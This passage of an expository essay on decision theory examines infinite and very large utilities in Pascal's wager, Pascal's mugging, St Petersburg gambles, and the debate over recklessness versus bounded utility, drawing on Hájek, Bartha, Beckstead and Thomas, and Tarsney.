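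Neither theory can represent a believer who values even an infinitesimal chance of salvation above a dollar. Chen and Rubio acknowledge this limitation with the example of Theresa, who must choose between two gods and would not give up the likelier one for any amount of money. If her probabilities for the two gods differ by a small enough infinitesimal, Chen and Rubio's continuity axiom implies that some bribe would work. Hájek's pairs avoid this limitation because any increase in the heavenly value, even an infinitesimal one, takes priority over any amount of money.

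### Measuring utility relative to the best outcome

Bartha tries to avoid both lists and exotic numbers. A real-valued utility has a direct meaning in terms of the gambles a person would accept, and he thinks lists and surreal numbers lack such a straightforward interpretation. His alternative is to assign utility ratios. U(A, B; Z) is the utility of A relative to B, measured from a base point Z that is no better than either. For ordinary preferences it is

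U(A, B; Z) = (u(A) − u(Z)) / (u(B) − u(Z)).

For preferences that violate continuity, Bartha defines the ratio U(A, B; Z) using preferences between gambles instead of the utility function u. If A is at least as good as B, then U(A, B; Z) = ∞ means that, for every positive probability p, the gamble pA + (1 − p)Z is at least as good as B. For example, salvation is infinitely good relative to a dollar, with getting nothing as the baseline, if any positive chance of salvation, with nothing otherwise, is at least as good as the dollar. This definition gives "infinite" a clear meaning without treating infinity as an amount of value.

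Bartha defines the other ratios by a threshold. Suppose B lies between A and Z, and the probability of A in a gamble between A and Z rises from 0. The threshold α is the point where the gamble stops being worse than B. Continuity would guarantee that the gamble at α is exactly as good as B, but Bartha needs only the threshold, which exists even without continuity. A then has utility 1/α relative to B, and B has utility α relative to A. For salvation and the dollar the threshold is 0, so salvation has utility ∞ relative to the dollar, and the dollar has utility 0 relative to salvation.

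Bartha proves that the ordering conditions, the conditions on better prizes and better chances, and the rule for compound gambles are enough to guarantee a unique relative utility function. The relative utility of a gamble is then its expected relative utility:

U(pA + (1 − p)A′, B; Z) = p·U(A, B; Z) + (1 − p)·U(A′, B; Z).

This leads to a new rule for decisions with finitely many acts and states, which is to maximise expected utility relative to the best outcome. In the wager the best outcome is salvation. Relative to itself it has utility 1, and the three earthly outcomes have utility 0. For someone who gives God's existence a probability of 0.01, the calculation is:

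| | God exists (0.01) | God does not exist (0.99) | Expected relative utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Toss a coin | 0.5 | 0 | 0.005 |
| Wager against God | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Wagering wins, and the coin toss is worth half as much. Schlesinger's tie-breaker is now a consequence of the theory.

The zeros hide all differences between earthly outcomes. Calculating relative to an earthly outcome recovers these differences, but then wagering and tossing the coin both come to ∞ again. Bartha therefore cautions that the test does not always identify the best act. It finds acts that are "Z-optimal", meaning that no alternative is better by enough to show up when measured from Z. For example, two ways of wagering for God might each have a 0.01 chance of salvation, with one also bringing an extra dollar if God does not exist. Both score 0.01, although the one with the dollar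 is better. The best act is always Z-optimal, so when only one act passes the test, as in the table, it must be the best. When acts tie, Bartha suggests striking out any act that never does better than another and does worse in some state, then recalculating from a higher base point if necessary.

Once infinite expectations differ in size, probabilities matter again. Suppose the same person gives a probability of 0.02 to a different god, who offers the same salvation only to atheists. Wagering against God now scores 0.02, twice as much as wagering for God. Bartha thinks this is not very troubling for Pascal, because the argument still applies to people with suitable probabilities. Chen and Rubio are more critical, concluding from similar examples that the wager no longer gives a reason for belief that holds regardless of how the evidence bears on rival gods and atheism.

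### Which axioms the theories repair

The four theories differ over continuity, but all of them restore the conditions on better prizes and better chances, which fail under ordinary ∞. Bartha shows that the condition on chances follows from the one on prizes together with the ordering and compound-gamble conditions.

| Theory | Form of utility | Continuity |
|---|---|---|
| Hausner | Lists of real numbers | Dropped |
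| Herzberg | Hyperreal numbers | Holds with hyperreal probabilities |
| Chen and Rubio | Surreal numbers | Holds with surreal probabilities |
| Bartha | Ratios, which may be ∞ | Dropped |

None of them restores continuity with real probabilities, and no choice of numbers could, because the believer's preferences themselves violate the axiom.

### A reward that cannot be bettered

Hájek also objects that such repairs conflict with Pascal's theology. Pascal wrote that "unity joined to infinity adds nothing to it", and Hájek takes him to mean that salvation is the best thing possible. The ordinary ∞ fits this, because ∞ + 1 = ∞. But ½·∞ = ∞ as well, so tossing a coin to decide whether to wager for God has the same expected utility as wagering for God. If salvation is worth ω instead, the coin toss is worth less, but salvation is no longer the best thing possible, because ω + 1 is greater than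 ω and ω² is infinitely greater. Pairs have the same problem, because one can always add a third kind of value that takes priority over the other two. Pascal needs a reward that nothing can improve but that is worth less at lower odds, and Hájek sees no prospect of finding one. He concludes that any version of the wager will be either invalid or unfaithful to Pascal's theology.

Bartha answers that utility ratios meet both demands. Relative to any earthly good, salvation has utility ∞, and no outcome can have utility ∞ + 1. Relative to salvation, an even chance of it has utility ½. One can still ask why no outcome could be infinitely better than salvation. Bartha replies that his theory doesn't fix the number of levels of utility in advance and is consistent with salvation being at the top.

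Chen and Rubio reply that utilities only represent preferences, so the existence of the number ω² does not show that any possible reward is worth ω². One could give an apple the utility ω and salvation ω² without changing the preferences they represent. This reply would also help the other theories. I find no answer to it in the mathematics of the dilemma, which concerns the size of numbers and not the rewards a person can compare.

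Herzberg tries to meet Hájek's demand by assigning each outcome a single number. He adds to the real numbers an infinite value I and its fractions qI, for every q between 0 and 1. Adding a real number to I or to one of its fractions changes nothing, so I + 1 = I, but a smaller fraction is worth less, so ½I is less than I. His theorem for this scale requires the person to be indifferent among all outcomes except salvation. Without that restriction, independence would fail as before, because a 0.01 chance of salvation would be worth 0.01I whether the alternative was a happy life or a miserable one, even though the person preferred the happy life.

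Herzberg defends the restriction on theological grounds, arguing that God might leave unbelievers unpunished and that peace of mind and fellowship might make up for whatever believers sacrifice. But a person with these preferences cares only about the probability of salvation. Ordinary utilities of 1 for salvation and 0 for everything else would represent these preferences equally well without violating continuity. The theorem therefore answers Hájek only in a case where the infinite value makes no difference to any choice. Herzberg favours the hyperreal version, partly because he doubts that salvation is beyond improvement. A saved person might be happier if their loved ones were saved too.

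### Whose preferences the theorems represent

The theorems start from a person's preferences and show how to represent them. Bartha accepts that this reverses the usual order of the wager, which starts from the infinite value of salvation and derives the ranking of gambles from it. On his definition, salvation has infinite relative utility only for someone who already has Pascal's preferences. His theory can show such a person that their preferences are coherent and that they should wager outright instead of tossing a coin to decide. He concedes that the argument has "no grip whatsoever" on anyone else, and the other three theories give them no more reason to adopt Pascal's preferences.

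## Pascal's mugging and very large finite stakes

Someone who doesn't share Pascal's preferences can still face an argument like his, with a huge finite reward in place of the infinite one. Such rewards are consistent with the continuity axiom, and if utility is unbounded, there is always a larger one.

### A promise of 10¹⁸ happy days

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines a mugger who has forgotten his gun and has to bargain for Pascal's wallet. (Eliezer Yudkowsky had named the problem in a 2007 blog post.) This Pascal maximises expected utility, and his utility is proportional to his number of happy days, without limit. The mugger claims to have magical powers. Before naming a reward, he asks how likely it is that he has them and would use them to keep any promise, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. The wallet holds 10 livres, worth one happy day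 to Pascal, and the mugger offers 10¹⁸ happy days for it. The offer has an expected value of

10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100 happy days.

Pascal hands over the wallet.

The mugger stresses that his powers are "strictly finite", and Pascal's preferences satisfy continuity. If the prize has utility 10¹⁸, the wallet 1 and nothing 0, Pascal is indifferent between keeping his wallet and handing it over when the probability of getting the prize is 10⁻¹⁸. He pays because his credence is 10⁻¹⁶, a hundred times higher. If he had said 10⁻²⁰, a prize with utility 10²² would have worked equally well. Continuity doesn't protect him, because the mugger chooses the prize after hearing the probability.

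Pascal would do better to trust larger promises less. He does this earlier in the dialogue, when he gives a 1-in-1,000 chance that the mugger would repay ten times the wallet's contents but a much lower chance that he would repay 2,000 times. If Pascal's credence in a promise of N days never exceeded 1/N, no promise would be worth more than the wallet. However, the axioms constrain preferences between gambles with given probabilities, and don't require anyone's credences to fall that fast.

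A finite version of Pascal's wager works the same way. Jordan advised Pascalians to settle for a finite reward, and Hájek and Jackson explain how large it must be. The wager has a finite audience, so there is a lowest probability among the members who give God's existence a positive probability. Suppose it is one in a trillion, and no one loses more than 10 units of happiness by wagering. A reward of more than ten trillion units then makes wagering the better choice for all of them. Continuity holds, and tossing a coin over whether to wager is worth less than wagering outright. But the argument still works only if everyone values salvation that highly, and a newcomer with a lower credence might need a larger reward.

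### A gamble that acts like an infinite prize

An unbounded utility scale avoids the continuity objection only if every gamble has finitely many possible outcomes. Such a scale includes outcomes x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, with utilities of at least 2, 4, 8 and so on. Let S be the gamble that yields these outcomes with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. This is a version of the St Petersburg gamble, an eighteenth-century puzzle about a game with an infinite expected payoff. Each outcome adds at least 1 to the expected utility of S, so the total is not finite.

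The proof that S violates continuity can avoid infinite sums:

1. Let Sₙ be the gamble that matches S for the first n outcomes and yields nothing otherwise. Its expected utility is at least n.
2. S never turns out worse than Sₙ, so a chance p of S is at least as good as the same chance of Sₙ, which is worth at least pn.
3. For any positive p, choose n larger than 1/p. The chance of S then beats a dollar with utility 1.

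Any positive chance of S is therefore better than the dollar, as with salvation, even though every outcome of S is finite. So no gamble between S and nothing is exactly as good as the dollar.

Besides unbounded utility, the proof requires that the person have preferences over gambles with infinitely many outcomes and that continuity apply to those gambles. Step 2 also assumes dominance, the principle that an option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens. *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes*, an online essay, shows that the four axioms are not enough because they fix the value of finite mixtures only. A person can satisfy them while giving an infinite gamble a utility unrelated to those of its outcomes. For example, a person who gave S a utility of 7 would rank it below S₈, which never turns out better than S,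 and so would violate dominance.

Kosonen (2022) says in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* that the standard axioms of expected utility theory require bounded utility. That is too strong if the axioms cover only gambles with finitely many outcomes. But it would be hard to rule out gambles with infinitely many outcomes altogether, because someone who has no idea how large a finite reward the mugger has in mind may already give some probability to every whole number of days.

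### Whether continuity is the principle at fault

Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, agree that something is wrong with preferences that allow St Petersburg gambles, but they don't blame the failure of continuity. In their example, Lin values money linearly and has a ticket for a St Petersburg gamble, in which coin tosses decide whether she wins $2, $4, $8 and so on. The ticket is worth more to her than any finite sum. But it is certain to pay a finite amount, so it is worth less to her than anything better than every finite sum. No possible outcome is exactly as good as the ticket, so even exotic utilities such as surreal numbers cannot give it a value.

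A stranger offers Lin $100 to swap her ticket for one that depends on a different coin. The round trip to make the swap costs only $50, so Lin goes. When she arrives, she learns that the stranger's ticket has paid $16. The swap would now give her $116, but her own unresolved ticket is worth more than that to her, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She would have refused the swap whatever the stranger's ticket had paid, and she could have known this before she left.

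Russell and Isaacs trace the problem to the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Under this principle, one option is better than another overall if it is better given each possibility on a finite or countably infinite list that covers every case. Given any result for her own ticket, Lin prefers the stranger's, and given any result for the stranger's, she prefers her own. The principle would therefore make each ticket better than the other. Lin also violates Countable Independence, which extends independence to mixtures of infinitely many gambles. Russell and Isaacs argue that the finite versions of these principles have no better support than the countable ones, because people who violate either can choose a plan that is sure to turn out worse than another, or pay to avoid information.

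Russell and Isaacs reject continuity as a requirement of rationality and treat it as a mathematical convenience. Complete and transitive preferences satisfy Countable Independence exactly when they can be represented, as in Hausner's theorem, by lists of numbers compared in dictionary order, with each entry bounded above and below. The lists can be infinitely long, but there cannot be an endless series of goods, each infinitely better than the last.

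Countable Independence rules out nearly the opposite of what continuity over finite gambles rules out. It allows salvation to be infinitely better than a dollar, but it doesn't allow the value of finite prizes to grow without limit.

Russell and Isaacs admit that they are unsure about their own conclusion because of a case involving Methuselah. Suppose he would prefer any chance of extra life, however small, to a sure dollar, as long as the extra life were long enough. His preferences seem reasonable, but they violate Countable Independence if no finite lifespan is infinitely better than a dollar.

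A utility scale that is unbounded in both directions leads to a contradiction even without continuity. Suppose a gamble has outcomes with utilities 1, −2, 7, −14, 31, −62 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If the first outcome is paired with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, each pair has an expected utility of 0, so the whole gamble should be no better than a sure 0. If the first outcome is instead left alone and the second is paired with the third, the fourth with the fifth, and so on, the first outcome has utility 1 and each pair has an expected utility of 1, so the gamble should be at least as good as a sure 1. By transitivity, 0 would then be at least as good as 1. Besides transitivity and ordinary finite trade-offs, the argument requires only that a mixture of gambles cannot be better than an outcome if none of the gambles is, and cannot be worse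 than an outcome if all of the gambles are at least as good as it. It does not require infinite gambles to have real-valued utilities.

### Fifty thousand trades with the devil

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that abandoning expected utility theory isn't enough to escape these problems. In their example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the payoff by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years and has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

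Every theory must be timid, be reckless or deny transitivity. In a timid theory, at some point no finite payoff, however large, makes up for a slight fall in probability. If a theory isn't timid, some larger finite payoff always compensates for the next slight fall, and finitely many such falls can take the probability from certainty down to any positive level. If the theory also accepts transitivity, the last gamble is better than the original sure payoff, which makes the theory reckless. The argument uses neither continuity nor independence. Within expected utility theory, recklessness amounts to having no upper bound on the utility of finite payoffs, and timidity to having one.

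Beckstead and Thomas then show that recklessness about finite payoffs leads to the attitude that Pascal's wager requires. Suppose that an eternity of happiness is better than any finite number of happy years. Take any finite number of happy years, x, and any positive probability, p. By recklessness, a chance p of some larger finite number, y, is better than x for sure. Eternity is better than y, so by dominance a chance p of eternity is at least as good as a chance p of y. By transitivity, a chance p of eternity is then better than x for sure. Any positive chance of eternity is therefore better than any finite number of happy years for sure, which violates continuity. A reckless person who accepts dominance and transitivity can keep continuity only by holding that no possible outcome is better than every finite one.

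Infinite payoffs are a problem for people who use reckless reasoning to compare very large finite stakes. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, quotes Bostrom's estimate that a future interstellar civilisation could support at least 10⁵² human lives. Raising the probability of such a future by 10⁻³⁰ would then be worth 10²² lives. Balfour, in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, imagines a mugger who exploits research of this kind. But with a slightly stronger dominance principle, a reckless theory ranks any increase in the chance of an infinite payoff above every finite gain. A project that raised that chance by 10⁻¹⁰⁰ would outrank one that saved 10²² lives for certain. Finite stakes would matter only when two options offered the same chance of an infinite payoff.

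Beckstead and Thomas caution that this may make little difference to ordinary decisions. Helping civilisation survive and flourish is probably among the best ways to achieve either kind of payoff, since a flourishing civilisation would be well placed to find an infinite good if one is possible. The reasons for acting would still change, however. The main reason not to smoke might be to live until someone discovers how to provide infinite value, and avoiding the misery of lung cancer would be a minor consideration. In other circumstances the choices would change too. Even if our descendants were nearly certain that infinite value was impossible, they might spend almost everything they had on looking for it instead of building a utopia.

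### Whether violating continuity stops the mugger

Continuity doesn't stop Pascal from giving the mugger his wallet, but perhaps violating it would. The economist Robert Aumann argued in 1977 that utility should be bounded. If it were not, then for any long and happy life there would be a prize so good that a person would prefer a 1-in-10¹⁰⁰ chance of it, with death otherwise, to that life. In *Nonstandard numbers for qualitative decision making*, Lehmann replies that this is an argument against unbounded utility, not infinite utility. Lehmann imagines a patient who will die within weeks without surgery, and who could reasonably prefer the operation at any positive chance of a long and happy life. If such a life has infinite utility and nothing is better, Aumann's prize doesn't exist.

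This stops a mugger who asks people to risk their lives for lesser goods, but Bostrom's mugger takes money and offers life. If extra life has lexical priority over money, we can write the value of each option as a pair, with life first. Giving up the wallet for a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of one extra day is then worth (10⁻¹⁶, −1), which ranks above keeping it, (0, 0). When life and money shared one scale, the mugger had to promise more than 10¹⁶ days, but now a single day is enough. The same problem arises for people who give priority to avoiding catastrophe, like Stefánsson's cautious planners. If a mugger threatened a catastrophe, they would value even a tiny reduction in its probability more than the wallet.

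If both the sacrifice and the prize are higher goods, Aumann's gamble arises again unless those goods have an upper limit. It would arise, for example, if some lives were twice as good as a long and happy one, others ten times as good, and so on without end. Lehmann avoids it by assuming that a long and happy life may be the best possible outcome. But an upper limit avoids the gamble equally well without infinite utility, and the resulting preferences satisfy continuity. If death has utility 0, a long and happy life 0.99, and no outcome more than 1, a person with that life would refuse any gamble with more than a 1% risk of death.

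Ignoring every outcome with a probability below some threshold stops Bostrom's mugger, but it violates the indifference form of continuity. With a threshold of one in 100,000, a gamble on a prize of 10¹⁸ days is worth far more than the wallet if the probability of winning is at or above the threshold and nothing if it is below, so the gamble is never exactly as good as the wallet. The example still satisfies the other form of continuity, which requires only that some mixtures be better than the wallet and others worse. The rule can violate one form without the other here because it also violates independence.

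Beckstead and Thomas object that the rule depends on how finely one describes the outcomes. Ten years of happy life could count as one likely outcome or as many slightly different ones, each improbable enough to ignore. Their improved version, which ignores the extreme ends of a gamble except to break ties, avoids this problem but still allows a mugger to succeed at a probability of 0.000011.

### What bounded utility costs

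A bound on utility can block the mugging without giving up continuity, but only if the bound is low enough. If Pascal's credence that the mugger will deliver the prize is 10⁻¹⁶, he should hand over his wallet only if the prize is worth more than 10¹⁶ times as much as the wallet. If no prize can be worth that much, he can refuse every offer. If the bound is 10²⁰ times the value of the wallet, he should accept an offer that exceeds the 10¹⁶ threshold.

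Bounds have odd consequences elsewhere. In one of Beckstead and Thomas's examples, 10¹⁰ years of happy life already come very close to the upper limit. Compare two bets on a fair coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10¹⁰ happy years | 1 hour of misery |
| B | 10⁸⁰ happy years | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |

The additional years in B add almost nothing, so the extra second of misery can make A the better bet. A bound on the total value of the world also makes helping people today less important if enough good things happened long ago in distant galaxies. Kosonen adds that if the value of an outcome is the sum of people's well-being, a theory with bounded utility sometimes recommends gambles that are better for no one and worse for some.

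The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson prefers to accept recklessness, which he calls fanaticism. *Expected value theory is fanatical, but that's a good thing* opens his defence with a choice between two charities. For $2,000, one will certainly prevent a death from malaria. The other offers a tiny chance of an enormous benefit by researching how to compute with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. According to Hájek and Jackson, Wilkinson thinks that favouring long shots like this is much easier to accept than the consequences of rejecting recklessness.

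Tarsney argues that a bound doesn't even remove what people dislike about recklessness. Most real decisions concern small changes to middling probabilities, such as the effect of one vote on an election. A general ban on recklessness would have to say that some sure improvement always outweighs a small enough shift in probability between any two outcomes. Tarsney proves that such a ban leads in a circle. A simplified version has three equally likely states, with numbers that rank outcomes from worse to better:

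| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P₀ | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| P₁ | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| P₂ | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| P₃ | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each step down the table improves two states by one level and makes the third much worse. Suppose that a one-level improvement everywhere always outweighs moving a 1/3 probability from a good outcome to a bad one. Then P₁ is better than P₀, P₂ is better than P₁, and P₃ is better than P₂. But P₃ gives 3 for certain and P₀ gives 4, so P₀ is better than P₃ and the preferences form a circle. With a million states, each shift has a probability of one in a million and the circle is longer. The proof needs only three assumptions: preferences don't go in circles, a better sure outcome is preferable to a worse one, and every outcome could be improved.

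Bounded expected utility never produces such circles, so it cannot satisfy the general ban if the other two assumptions hold. Suppose a person with bounded utility expects humanity to survive and the future to be very good. Saving a life would then probably improve a world already near the upper limit of utility, so it may count for less than a minuscule reduction in the risk of extinction. Bounded utility can therefore favor a long shot in this case, even though the bound lets Pascal refuse the mugger.

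None of this establishes that recklessness is rationally required. Tarsney notes that the existing arguments for it, including Wilkinson's, need stronger premises than the argument against a general ban. He suggests that people who dislike recklessness should allow gaps in their preferences, ranking neither the long shot nor the sure improvement above the other. A person with such gaps can decline many long shots in a row, provided they treat each choice as a preference and keep their later choices consistent with it. In the table, someone who had moved from P₀ to P₁ and then to P₂ would have to refuse P₃. This policy gives up completeness, and the only reason Tarsney offers for preferring it to recklessness is that recklessness is so counterintuitive.
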